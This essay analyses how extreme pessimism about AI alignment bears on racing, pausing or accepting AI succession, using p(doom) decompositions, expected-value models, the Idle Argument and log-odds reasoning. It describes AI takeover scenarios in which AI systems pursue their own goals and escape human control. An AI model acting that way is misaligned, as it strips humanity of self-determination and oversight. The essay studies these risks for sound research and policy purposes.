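# Extreme pessimism about alignment: whether it favors racing, pausing or handing the future to AI

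## What extreme pessimism claims and what a choice under it depends on

Extreme pessimism about AI alignment is the belief that people have almost no chance of keeping control of a superintelligence built soon with present methods. A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Nobody has built one yet, though several companies are trying. People who hold this belief disagree sharply about what to do. Some conclude that nothing anyone does matters any more, while others conclude that the world should hurry to build AI, stop building it, or welcome it as humanity's successor. These conclusions contradict one another, so the belief alone cannot support them all. Each needs further premises, which writers often leave unstated.

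Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers, or humanity, want it to pursue. It is hard partly because a modern system's behavior comes from an automated training process rather than from code that engineers write line by line. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that this process sets hundreds of billions or trillions of numerical weights, which no one can adjust by hand to give the system a chosen goal.

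Control is a broader term than alignment. People have control of a superintelligence if they can still direct or stop it, or if it is aligned, in which case they may not need to. A superintelligence that is neither aligned nor under human direction is called uncontrolled AI.

### Who the extreme pessimists are

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold that if any group builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques" and today's understanding of AI, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They say they are not exaggerating. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and Soares is its president.

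The claim is about what would happen if someone built superintelligence, and it leaves open whether anyone will. Yudkowsky and Soares call the situation "not hopeless" because people can still prevent it from being built. They also don't seem to want to prevent it forever. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who disagrees with them about policy, notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that they propose a treaty with no end date, yet appear to favor building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay and with the help of genetically engineered geniuses.

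Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist and former adviser to the same institute, is even more pessimistic, and for a different reason. Yampolskiy puts the chance of catastrophe between 99.9% and 99.999999%. The argument is that no present or future method could fully control a superintelligence. If that is right, a delay can postpone the disaster but cannot make the eventual attempt much safer.

Most of the alarm in the news in late 2026 concerned risk estimates of a very different size. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training chatbots on human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, opened that November's Hinton Lectures by warning of a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The transcript, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), describes a takeover as AI systems pursuing their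 own goals and controlling what happens on Earth, so that even an American president who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he would consider the loss of self-determination terrible even if nobody did.

Christiano said that any number is an expression of subjective opinion, but he estimated about a 50% chance of an AI takeover if the world built AI as quickly and easily as it could. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a world that builds AI with the methods at hand, and they put the chance of survival near zero. The difference matters because an argument that holds when the chance of a good outcome is 1% may well fail when it is 50%.

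Other prominent estimates are lower. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer, called 10% a "not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, assuming AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Scher and colleagues, who work at Yudkowsky's institute, think 10% would already justify an international halt. So a person can want a halt without being an extreme pessimist, but it is less clear that extreme pessimism commits someone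 to wanting one.

### Three probabilities inside p(doom)

A person's p(doom) is their probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. It has become a standard interview question, but Yudkowsky wishes people would stop using it. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a LessWrong post, reproduces Yudkowsky's objections that people with the same number may have wildly different models of the world, that most of them have no training in stating calibrated probabilities, and that the number ends up being treated like an astrological sign. Yudkowsky's first objection, which matters most for decisions, is that a probability of doom is useful only if it is conditional on an action.

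A single p(doom) mixes at least three things, namely the chance of disaster if somebody builds superintelligence now, the chance of disaster if somebody builds it later, and the chance that anybody builds it at all. Splitting that last chance into "now" and "only later" gives

p(doom) = (chance of building now × chance of disaster from building now) + (chance of building only later × chance of disaster from building later).

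Here are three invented people who would all give an interviewer the same answer.

| | Somebody builds now | Disaster from building now | Somebody builds only later | Disaster from building later | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist who thinks a permanent halt has even odds | 50% | 98% | 0% | 98% | 49% |
| Moderate who expects no halt | 100% | 49% | 0% | 49% | 49% |
| Pessimist who puts faith in delay | 40% | 98% | 50% | 20% | 49% |

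The moderate has given up on a halt and thinks safety research has a fair chance of mattering, so the moderate would probably put effort into that research. The pessimist who believes in delay thinks that building AI later instead of now would cut the risk from 98% to 20%. For the pessimist in the top row, delay doesn't change the odds, so the halt would have to last forever. Yampolskiy's view of the technical problem resembles the top row, while Yudkowsky and Soares, if Bostrom reads them correctly, are closer to the bottom row.

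Real people's estimates raise the same problem. In September 2026 Christiano, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, estimated an "all-things-considered" risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4% over one year and 15% over three. Christiano gave the coin-flip estimate two months later. The difference doesn't mean that Christiano's estimate of the same risk more than tripled, because the September figures average over everything that companies and governments might do within a fixed period, while the coin flip assumes the fastest possible course and has no end date. Christiano's view may also have changed somewhat. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), Christiano raised the chance of a sustained acceleration in AI progress from one half to about two thirds over the same two months. Conditions can also change when other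 people repeat an estimate. Rob Wiblin, introducing the recorded lectures, put the risk at perhaps 50% "if we don't take significant additional precautions", which is a looser condition than building as fast as possible.

The LessWrong post's remedy is to distinguish the probability of doom if superintelligence is built soon with present techniques from the probability of doom all things considered. A commenter objects that the people who eventually build superintelligence will use the techniques of their own day, so the first number may drastically overstate the risk. This objection is fair when that number is treated as a forecast, but weaker when it is used in a decision about building soon. Another commenter points out that "doom" covers several events, including AI takeover, human extinction and the loss of all value in the future, and that these probably have quite different probabilities.

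Yudkowsky would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. Several commenters found this no clearer. The question doesn't specify whose policy it would be or, since any policy leaves some risk, how much risk can remain for it to count as prevention. It seems better to keep the probabilities and state what each one is conditional on.

### Expected value, and whose lives count

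Expected value is the usual tool for comparing acts with uncertain results. An act's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability given that act. A treatment that gives a patient a one-in-ten chance of thirty more years, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of three years, so by this standard the patient should prefer a treatment that gives four years for certain. An all-things-considered p(doom) is no use in this calculation because it already includes a guess about which act people will choose. The method also requires putting every outcome on a single scale of value, and people with different moral views may disagree about where each outcome belongs.

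Much of that disagreement is about whose interests count, so two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about what to do. A person-affecting view counts only benefits and harms to people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. An impersonal view also counts the lives of people who may or may not come to exist. Bostrom observes that the risk of individual death stands out on the first view, while the risk of extinction dominates on the second. Suppose a halt delays a benevolent superintelligence by thirty years. Many people who are now over sixty will die before it can cure anything, which is a large loss on a person-affecting view. On an impersonal view, thirty years is a small fraction of a future that might last for many thousands of centuries, whereas extinction would mean the loss of everyone who would have lived in it.

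### The comparison

Let c be the chance of control if we build now, and h the chance that an attempted halt holds. Building now is a gamble with the expected value

G = c × (value of controlled AI) + (1 − c) × (value of uncontrolled AI).

If people attempt a halt instead, then with probability h they get a world without superintelligence. With probability 1 − h the halt fails and they face the gamble G after all. Either way they bear the cost of trying. The attempt is therefore worth

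h × (value of a world without superintelligence) + (1 − h) × G − (cost of the attempt).

Subtract G, the value of simply building, and the attempt comes out better when

h × (value of a world without superintelligence − G) > cost of the attempt.

The losses from attempting a halt include any harm done if it fails. For instance, a failed halt might leave less careful developers in the lead and so lower c. The three probabilities inside p(doom) all affect the choice. The chance of disaster from building now is 1 − c, if uncontrolled AI counts as a disaster. The chance that anybody builds depends on h. The chance of disaster from building later affects the value of a world without superintelligence, because a halt is worth more if it leads to a much safer attempt than if it leads to one as risky as building now.

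Suppose, for illustration, that human extinction has a value of 0, a world without superintelligence 10 and controlled AI 100, and that uncontrolled AI means extinction. If c is 2%, G is 2. If a halt has a 10% chance of holding, the expected gain from attempting one is 0.1 × (10 − 2), or 0.8, so the attempt is worthwhile if its expected harm is less than 0.8. Now suppose that a failed halt cuts c from 2% to 1%, which lowers G from 2 to 1. Failure has a 90% probability, so the expected harm is 0.9. That is slightly more than the expected gain, so on these numbers the attempt is a mistake.

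Deeper pessimism reverses that result. With c at 0.1%, G is only 0.1 and the left side rises to 0.99. The loss from halving c is now about 0.045, because c was already so small. So the risk that a botched halt would reduce our chances matters to a moderate, but it matters less as c approaches zero. Other harms, such as a war over enforcement, do not shrink with c.

Nobody has measured h or the cost, but Scher and colleagues discuss both. The agreement they propose, led by the United States and China, would forgo useful AI capabilities, open some paths to authoritarian rule, give up the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and hurt industry and financial markets. They also concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. The value of h depends heavily on who takes part. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up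 in around six months, and that if the United States and China both paused without global enforcement, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

A small c does not settle the comparison, because c affects only G. To be indifferent, a pessimist must also believe that h is near zero, so that an attempted halt has almost no effect. Acceleration, or bringing superintelligence about sooner, requires controlled AI to be enormously valuable. If c is 2% and uncontrolled AI is worth zero, controlled AI must be worth more than fifty times a world without superintelligence for the gamble to beat that world. Bostrom looks for such value in the centuries of extra life that a well-behaved superintelligence might give to people now living. The case for a pause requires h to be far enough above zero to outweigh the pause's downsides. It also requires a status quo worth keeping, which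 someone who expects nuclear war or an engineered plague to wipe us out anyway might deny. Successionists, who think it acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity as the leading form of life, favor handing the future to AI. Their position requires uncontrolled AI to be worth more than a world without superintelligence. If it is, and c is near zero, then G is roughly the value of uncontrolled AI, and a halt would be a loss even if it had no other downsides and were certain to hold.

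## Whether near-certain doom makes the choice indifferent

A short argument leads some people from the thought that we are probably doomed to the conclusion that nothing we do matters:

1. Either we are doomed or we are not.
2. If we are doomed, any effort to prevent it is wasted.
3. If we are not doomed, any effort to prevent it is unnecessary.
4. So the effort is pointless either way.
5. So we may as well go faster.

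The argument contains no probabilities, so it doesn't depend on pessimism. Somebody who put the risk from AI at 1% could go through the same five steps, and so could a driver deciding whether to wear a seat belt. Step 5 also needs another premise, because if nothing affects whether we are doomed, that is at most a reason not to care about the pace. Anyone who prefers to go faster must have another reason, such as the profits or convenience of better AI in the meantime.

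### The Idle Argument

Greek philosophers called this reasoning the Idle Argument. Cicero gives the standard version in *On Fate*. If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, you won't, whether or not you call one. One or the other is fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor. Cicero says the argument deserves its name because anyone who accepted it would do nothing at all in life. He notes that it works just as well without fate, if "you will recover" has simply been true, or false, from all eternity. That version is closer to the argument about AI, since a person can talk about doom without believing in fate.

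The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed in fate, so he had to explain why anyone should still call a doctor. He distinguished simple facts from complex ones. If Socrates is fated to die on a certain day, that is a simple fact, and he will die that day whatever he does. If Laius is fated to have a son, Oedipus, that is a complex fact, and it makes no sense to add "whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman", because his doing so must be fated too. Nor does it make sense to say that Milo will wrestle at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent. Chrysippus called such events "condestinate", or fated together, and thought that a patient's recovery and the doctor's visit could be condestinate too.

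Extinction by superintelligence is a complex fact in this sense, because it cannot happen unless somebody builds a superintelligence. Survival may likewise depend on a treaty or decades of research. So even people who believe the outcome is settled can't infer that it would be the same without the steps that lead to it.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chrysippus's reply seems exactly right, but it is not at all clear where the version without fate goes wrong. The philosopher Michael Dummett (1964) proposed an answer in *Bringing About the Past*, while discussing whether an act could influence earlier events. His example is an argument popular in London during the wartime bombing. The siren sounds and you set off for the shelter. A fatalist tells you that either a bomb will kill you or it won't. If it will, your precautions will be ineffective, and if it won't, they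 are unnecessary.

Dummett concedes that if a bomb is going to kill you, any precautions you take will be ineffective, but he denies that if you are going to survive, they are superfluous. The fatalist starts from "you will survive", infers "if you take no precautions, you will survive", and concludes that precautions make no difference. The inference is valid in a weak sense of "if", in which an if-statement is true whenever its first half is false. But if you go to the shelter, "if you stay at home, you will survive" and "if you stay at home, you will die" are both true in that sense, simply because you don't stay at home. The shelter is effective only if you would survive by going and die by staying, and the fatalist has given no reason to doubt that. If a bomb destroys your empty bedroom that night, it was true all evening that you were going to survive, because you were going to leave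 the house.

The flaw in step 3 of the argument about AI is that "we are not doomed" may be true only because people are going to make the effort. Step 2 is correct about whatever efforts people actually make, but if they make none, that may be why they are doomed.

### Dominance and its missing premise

Decision theorists describe the same mistake in terms of probabilities. One act dominates another if its outcome is better in every possible state of the world, and under the dominance principle a rational person prefers the dominant act. Titelbaum, in *Decision Theory*, illustrates how this can go wrong with a student deciding whether to study for an exam, an example that also opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. For the student, passing is worth 20 without studying and 18 with it, and failing is worth −3 without studying and −5 with it. Not studying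 is better by 2 whether the student passes or fails, so it dominates. Following the dominance principle here would be a terrible idea because studying affects whether the student passes.

The argument about AI has the same structure. Suppose survival is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and trying to prevent extinction subtracts 1 from either value.

| | Humanity survives | Humanity dies out |
|---|---|---|
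| Make the effort | 99 | −1 |
| Don't bother | 100 | 0 |

Not bothering is better in both columns. But suppose humanity has a 3% chance of surviving if people make the effort and a 1% chance if they don't. Making the effort has an expected value of 0.03 × 99 − 0.97 × 1, which is 2. Not bothering has an expected value of 0.01 × 100, which is 1. So the effort is worthwhile, even though extinction is at least 97% likely either way. Yudkowsky's essay "Death with Dignity" recommends working for small gains of this kind.

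Dominance reasoning is valid only if the act does not change how likely the states are. Titelbaum illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which a country decides whether to acquire nuclear weapons, knowing that its rival will make the same choice. War is worth −100 if both countries have the weapons and −50 if neither does, while peace is worth 0 with the weapons and 50 without them. Disarming is therefore better by 50 in both war and peace. But a believer in deterrence might think that the chance of war is 10% if the countries arm and 80% if they disarm. Arming then has an expected value of −10 and disarming −30. Given the same values, someone who thinks that weapons have no effect on the chance of war should still disarm. The two sides disagree about the probabilities, which these values can't settle. Similarly, a fatalist about AI has to show that effort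 doesn't change the odds, which is the point in dispute.

An action can change the probability of an outcome by being evidence for it, without causing it. Titelbaum imagines a drinker who worries that ordering a third cocktail would be a sign of an addictive personality, and so of a future as a smoker. Causal decision theorists conclude that the drinker may as well enjoy the cocktail, because it wouldn't cause the smoking. A fatalist could similarly say that efforts to stop AI are only a sign of a sensible civilization, which would have survived anyway. That seems hard to maintain about a treaty, which would help, if at all, by stopping people from building the AI that would kill them.

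Choosing different states can repair the dominance argument. In one state, doom is inevitable whatever people do, and in the other, their efforts could make a difference. Making the effort doesn't affect which state is true, so dominance reasoning is now legitimate. Effort wastes what people put into it if doom is inevitable, but may save everyone if it isn't. Unless the effort requires no sacrifice, neither choice dominates, and a pessimist has to estimate how likely each state is. Suppose the pessimist is 95% sure that doom is inevitable, and thinks that otherwise effort would raise the chance of survival from 20% to 60%. Overall, the chance rises from 1% to 3%, as in the example above. All of that gain comes from the 5% chance that doom isn't inevitable, so the decision depends on the size of that chance and on how much effort would help in that case.

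### Doomed if it is built, or doomed whatever anyone does

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the word "doomed", which leaves out a condition. It can mean that we are doomed if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, or that we are doomed whatever anyone does. Only the second belief supports indifference about whether to try to prevent the disaster. The first is a good reason not to build superintelligence with present methods, and is a reason for despair only if someone has already done so or nobody can prevent it.

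A pessimist who believes that building a superintelligence would doom humanity can conclude that humanity is doomed whatever anyone does only by assuming that the chance of a halt holding is about zero. That assumption is about governments, companies and computer chips, and evidence about how hard alignment is cannot establish it. The pessimist must also rule out that people could use a temporary delay to make the eventual attempt safer. Yampolskiy's view would largely rule this out, but it leaves open whether people could refrain from building a superintelligence at all.

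An individual may think, more modestly, that humanity could stop developing AI but that nothing they personally do will affect whether it does. This is often close to the truth, and it may be a good reason for a nurse or a bus driver to spend their evenings on something else. But the choice still matters for a government that could sign a treaty, or for the head of a leading AI company. Nor does a person's lack of influence justify trying to speed up AI development, since someone who can't delay it probably can't do much to accelerate it either.

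### What delay is worth if doom is certain

The case for indifference is strongest if AI is certain to kill everyone whatever anyone does. Even then, people may be able to affect when it happens. Anyone who recommends going faster must assume this, because people who can bring the disaster forward can also choose not to.

About 8 billion people are alive today, so delaying the disaster by a year would give them about 8 billion more years of life in total. Around 60 million people die in an ordinary year and would get only about half of the extra year on average, but this lowers the total by less than half of one percent. Eight billion life-years is equal to 100 million lifetimes of eighty years. A delay of one day would add about 22 million life-years.

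Delay would give people more years of life, and those years are worth having even if the same disaster kills everyone in the end. Doctors also only postpone death, and few people think a treatment is worthless because the patient will eventually die of something.

The moral disagreement about whose lives count makes little difference here, because a later catastrophe is better on both views. On a person-affecting view, later years of delay are worth somewhat less than the first because fewer of the people alive today would live to enjoy them. On an impersonal view, the lives of children born during the delay also count. The main thing that might favor speed is the cures and long lives that a well-behaved superintelligence could provide, but we have assumed that control is impossible. Someone who thinks control is merely very unlikely can't ignore that benefit so easily.

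Earlier doom would be no worse than later doom only if something unusual were true, such as the remaining years having no positive value on balance. Few people think this about their own lives, but somebody might think that the suffering of farm animals outweighs everything good in human life. That person would also need some assurance that uncontrolled AI wouldn't cause even more suffering.

Doom also might not be so bad for those who go through it. Christiano, for instance, thinks an AI takeover might leave people alive but powerless. If life afterwards were 90% as good as life before, a year of delay would be worth only about 0.8 billion life-years to people now alive, and if life were just as good, delay would be worth nothing to them. Someone might also think the AI systems would live lives good enough to make up for the loss of ours.

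Going faster might also improve the time that's left. Suppose that doom is due in ten years, and that hurrying would bring it forward to nine but give people better medicine and more money until then. Each of the nine years would have to be about 11% better to make up for the lost year. By the same calculation, if restrictions on AI delayed doom from ten years to eleven but made life more than about 9% worse throughout, people would be better off without them. Delay would also be a mistake if it made the disaster much crueler, though it is hard to see why it would.

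Finally, the date of doom might be as fixed as the outcome. In that case the choice really does make no difference, but going faster is also impossible.

### Whether messages of doom make people give up

People may act as if their choices make no difference, even if the argument for that view is bad. Psychologists use the word fatalism for the belief that one's actions have little or no effect on important outcomes, and *Fatalism in the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic* adopts this definition. If warnings of near-certain catastrophe make people fatalistic, then spreading extreme pessimism could make a halt less likely to hold. There is little evidence on this, especially for AI.

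*Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports one of the clearest experiments, which Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues ran with 3,610 people in the United States and Britain. They showed some participants, chosen at random, a high expert estimate of how infectious the virus was and showed others a low one. Participants who thought the virus was more infectious were less willing to take precautions. For each additional person they thought a patient would typically infect, they were about half a percentage point less likely to say they would take one of the precautions. That effect is small, but it could add up because many participants greatly overestimated how infectious the virus was.

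If you expect to catch a virus anyway, avoiding one gathering protects you less, so the participants were not necessarily making the fatalist's mistake. Extreme pessimism about AI doesn't reduce the benefit of avoidance in the same way, because the deadlier superintelligence would be, the more there is to gain by not building it.

In *Negative Affect, Fatalism, and Perceived Institutional Betrayal*, Hayes and Clerk tested a message closer to "doomed whatever anyone does". People who read that the pandemic was unstoppable and that fighting it might do more harm than good became more fatalistic, while a hopeful message about the effectiveness of people's efforts made people less fatalistic. This shows that messages can change the belief, but the outcome was fatalism itself, which may or may not lead people to do less.

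In climate research, the effect of gloomy messages seems to depend on how much effort the action takes. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* tested 11 interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. "Doom and gloom" messages increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media more than any other intervention. But the researchers write in Scientific American that the same messages made people put less effort into a task that earned tree plantings, and had no effect on beliefs or support for climate policy. Hopelessness is one possible explanation for the drop in effort. However, about half of the interventions reduced tree planting, so some participants may simply have been tired of the study by then.

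Other studies found smaller effects. In *Experimental evidence on the role of framing, difficulty and domain-similarity*, people who read doom-and-gloom arguments were no more likely to do a picture-sorting task for the environment than people who read neutral information, and slightly less likely when the researchers pooled all their studies. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* found that six messages shifted Americans' attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none increased donations. So when a gloomy message fails to make people give time or money, that is only weak evidence about gloom in particular.

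Doom messages may also affect trust. In *Psychological inoculation against climate doom*, O'Boyle, Shores and van der Linden (2026) observed 521 people on a simulated social media site. Those who found doom posts more manipulative had weaker intentions to act. This is only a correlation, and people who already had little interest in acting may have been quicker to see the posts as manipulative.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI risks on 1,063 respondents and found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilize people in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children had the most. Fatalism may not explain this result, since people may find extinction remote or implausible. The test also did not compare a message that AI might kill everyone with one that it almost certainly will.

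A larger climate experiment may come closer. Bilén, Sundemo and colleagues (2026), in *Misperceptions, Climate Change, and Policy Support*, surveyed more than 10,000 American adults, partly to learn whether "doomers" give up on policy or support extreme measures. They say little is known about this group, and cite earlier research in which about 60% of respondents in high-income countries thought climate change was likely to cause human extinction if nothing is done to limit it. Because that belief is conditional on doing nothing, people who hold it can still want to do a great deal.

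The experiment gives some participants scientific projections of climate damage, and gives others those projections together with forecasts of economic and population growth. Bilén, Sundemo and Löfgren (2025) predicted in the plan they registered beforehand, *Climate Doom and Policy Support*, that people who saw both would become less supportive of drastic measures such as fossil fuel bans. If doom mainly made people give up, one would expect the brighter picture to increase their support instead. The February 2026 presentation covered only preliminary patterns in about 6,000 responses, with no results yet on what the information caused people to do.

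## What a small improvement in very poor odds is worth

A pessimist who accepts that effort can change the odds still has to decide what a small change is worth. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles it but leaves a 99.8% chance of extinction. Yudkowsky proposed a way of thinking about such changes in "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy", a LessWrong post published on April 1, 2022. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has since moved into policy work. Some readers took the post for a joke because of the date, but a colleague replied, with the approval of Yudkowsky and Soares, that only the title and the last answer were jokes.

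### The logistic success curve

Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard, so survival was no longer a realistic goal. Because it is hard to stay motivated by a goal you don't expect to reach, he suggested the attainable goal of helping humanity die with slightly more dignity. This still required effort, since humanity would die with more dignity if, for instance, somebody had made a serious attempt at the problem, or an AI company's managers had at least heard a clear warning before they went ahead.

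Yudkowsky measures dignity in log odds of survival. If p is the chance of survival, the odds are p/(1 − p), so a chance of 0.1% means odds of 1 to 999. The log odds are the logarithm of that ratio, and one "bit" of log odds is a doubling of the odds. Writing x for the log odds in natural logarithms gives

p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The graph of this equation is an S-shaped curve, which Yudkowsky calls the logistic success curve. Its slope is p(1 − p). That is 0.25 when survival has even odds but only about 0.001 when the chance is 0.1%, so a small push in the middle of the curve does 250 times as much as an equal push near the bottom. A whole bit has these effects:

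| Chance of survival before | After one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |

Ten projects that each doubled the odds would raise humanity's chance of survival from 0.1% to just over 50%. The first would add a tenth of a percentage point and the tenth almost seventeen points, but measured in log odds, all ten contribute equally. Someone working on the first project who looks only at rounded percentages will see the chance go "from 0% to 0%", as Yudkowsky puts it, and may well give up.

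Small improvements are worth less at the bottom of the curve than in the middle, but they can still save many lives. With 8 billion people alive, raising the chance of survival by a tenth of a percentage point saves 8 million lives in expectation. Hardly anybody could add a whole bit alone, since that means doubling the odds, but suppose a project adds a thousandth of a bit. Starting from 0.1%, that raises the chance of survival by about 0.00007 percentage points, which saves about 5,500 lives in expectation. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, cites an estimate that one of the most cost-effective health charities saves a life for about $3,500. By that measure, the project does as much good as donating about $19 million to the charity. At even odds, the same thousandth of a bit would be worth about 1.4 million lives.

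Yudkowsky seems to have taken this difference into account when deciding how hard to work. The post describes working to exhaustion when survival seemed to have roughly even odds, then slowing down because effort matters less where the curve is flatter. Someone who cared only about log odds would have had no reason to slow down, since each bit would count the same anywhere on the curve.

### Where log odds and expected value disagree

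If people know exactly how each act would change the chance of survival, they will rank the acts the same way by log odds as by probability, because the two always rise together. The rankings can differ when an act's effect is uncertain. One commenter on the post compared a flat 0.5% chance of survival with a gamble that is equally likely to leave humanity with a 0.1% chance or a 1% chance. The gamble gives a 0.55% chance of survival overall, but the average of its two log odds corresponds to a chance of about 0.32%. Someone who maximizes average log odds would therefore choose the flat 0.5%, which makes humanity slightly more likely to die out.

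The commenter added that such a person may want to avoid learning how bad things are. If the gamble is over but you haven't seen the result, your estimate of humanity's chance of survival is 0.55%. Looking will change it to 0.1% or 1% and lower your log odds by 0.8 bits on average, even though humanity's situation hasn't changed. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's standard axioms of rational choice rule out preferences like this. A person who obeys them and cares only about whether humanity survives will maximize the probability that it does.

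Some replies defended log odds as a rule of thumb for the short term. One compared the pessimist to a gambler. A bet with a 51% chance of doubling your money and a 49% chance of losing it has a positive expected return, but if you stake everything on it ten times, you have about a 0.12% chance of having any left. Gamblers who expect many more bets, and who don't need unlimited wealth, do better by risking a fraction of their money each time. Similarly, pessimists who expect many more opportunities might do better by accumulating modest gains than by risking everything on one large gain.

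Another commenter objected that if you expect to improve the odds later, your present estimate should already be higher. Nine further doublings of the odds would take humanity from 0.1% to 34%, so someone whose considered estimate today is 0.1% must think those doublings have at most a 0.3% chance of happening. The first project can't get much of its value from nine others that almost certainly won't follow.

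The best defense of log odds may be a third commenter's comparison with certain puzzle-solving programs. Such a program changes one thing at a time to reduce the number of rules its answer breaks, although only an answer that breaks none will count. Log odds similarly help people notice progress while the percentages barely move. But when two projects compete for the same people or money, it seems better to compare how much each changes the overall probability.

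### Assuming that the plan works

Very poor odds can also make reckless plans look reasonable. Yudkowsky imagines a reader who has a clever scheme for saving the world and wants to act as if it will work, because if it doesn't, "we're all dead anyways". The reader can even appeal to expected value, by arguing that if humanity survives only in the worlds where the scheme works, the choice matters only in those worlds.

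Let q be the chance that the scheme's key assumption is true. Suppose the scheme adds a to the chance of survival if the assumption is true and subtracts b if it is false. The scheme is worth trying if

q × a > (1 − q) × b.

The reader's argument treats b as zero. That is justified only if humanity has no chance at all when the assumption is false, or if the scheme does no harm in that case. Yudkowsky thinks that desperate schemes usually do harm, partly because they take people and money away from more sensible work.

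Yudkowsky also expects people who make one convenient assumption to make more. When they meet another unpleasant fact, they tell themselves that they would be doomed if it were true, and assume that it isn't. If they make two independent assumptions that each have a 10% chance of being true, they are planning for a world that has a 1% chance of being real. A third such assumption lowers the chance to 0.1%. He thinks that if expected value ever justified such an assumption, it would justify exactly one in a lifetime, and that people who reason this way usually don't keep count.

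Suppose a scheme depends on two such assumptions and would raise the chance of survival by 20 percentage points if both were true. Both are true in only 1% of cases, so the scheme adds 0.2 points overall. If it also occupies people who could have added 0.3 points in the other 99% of cases, it loses 0.297 points and is a mistake. Its supporters might never notice, because they consider only the case where both assumptions are true, and in that case their plan is about 67 times as good as the alternative.

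Plans in an unfamiliar field also tend to work less well than they seem to on paper, which is another reason for suspicion. Yudkowsky guesses that a plan which looks certain to work has perhaps a 50% chance, and that one which looks 40% likely to work has practically none. Those two numbers aren't based on data, but few people would dispute the general tendency.

Ladish, in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted Yudkowsky's strategy but disliked the slogan "dying with dignity", which made Ladish think of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. The replacement comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which an "out" is a card that could still win the game for a losing player. A player who is far behind does better to work out which draws would lead to a win, however unlikely they are, and prepare for them than to try to lose more slowly.

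Ladish separates assumptions that are merely comfortable from things that have to go right for humanity to survive, which distinguishes his reasoning from the similar-sounding kind that Yudkowsky warns against. Suppose that survival requires both a treaty and a technical breakthrough. A researcher can then work on the breakthrough as if the treaty will hold, because the research can't save anyone if it doesn't, so b in the formula above really is zero. But the value of the work must still be multiplied by the chance of the treaty. If that chance is 10%, raising the chance of a breakthrough by 5 percentage points raises the chance of survival by half a point.

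Commenters on the LessWrong version of Ladish's post objected that a card player knows what is in the deck, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive, so people who play to the outs they can think of may ruin others they haven't noticed. One commenter suggested that if an out is that the next few turns go better than you expect, it is usually best to play sensibly and keep your options open. Another worried that a hundred people who each pursued a private out would get in one another's way. There was also a concern that a few readers with dangerous plans could outweigh many with harmless ones, because it is much easier to think of a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem. Ladish answered that people drawn to rash plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, and that lack of motivation was the more serious problem. The evidence for the second claim was one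 leading alignment researcher's remark that Yudkowsky's constant pessimism had made it harder to stay motivated.

### Doubt about the pessimistic model

Most people who believe that survival is nearly impossible would admit that they could be wrong about how AI works. Suppose a pessimist is 95% confident in a model on which humanity has a 0.1% chance, and gives the other 5% to a model on which it has a 40% chance. The overall chance is

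0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 40% = 0.095% + 2% ≈ 2.1%.

This is 21 times the pessimistic model's figure, and more than 95% of it comes from the model the pessimist thinks is probably false.

The two standards now recommend different work. Suppose one project would double the chance of survival on the pessimistic model, from 0.1% to 0.2%, and leave the hopeful one unchanged, while a second would raise the chance on the hopeful model from 40% to 44% and leave the pessimistic one unchanged. The first adds 0.095 percentage points to the overall chance and the second adds 0.2, so a person who maximizes expected value should choose the second. If you average the log odds across the models, however, the first project adds 0.95 bits and the second only 0.012, which makes the first look about 80 times better. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post made the general point that expected value favors work that would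 help if your model is wrong and humanity is nearer the middle of the curve, while log odds give no reason to prefer it.

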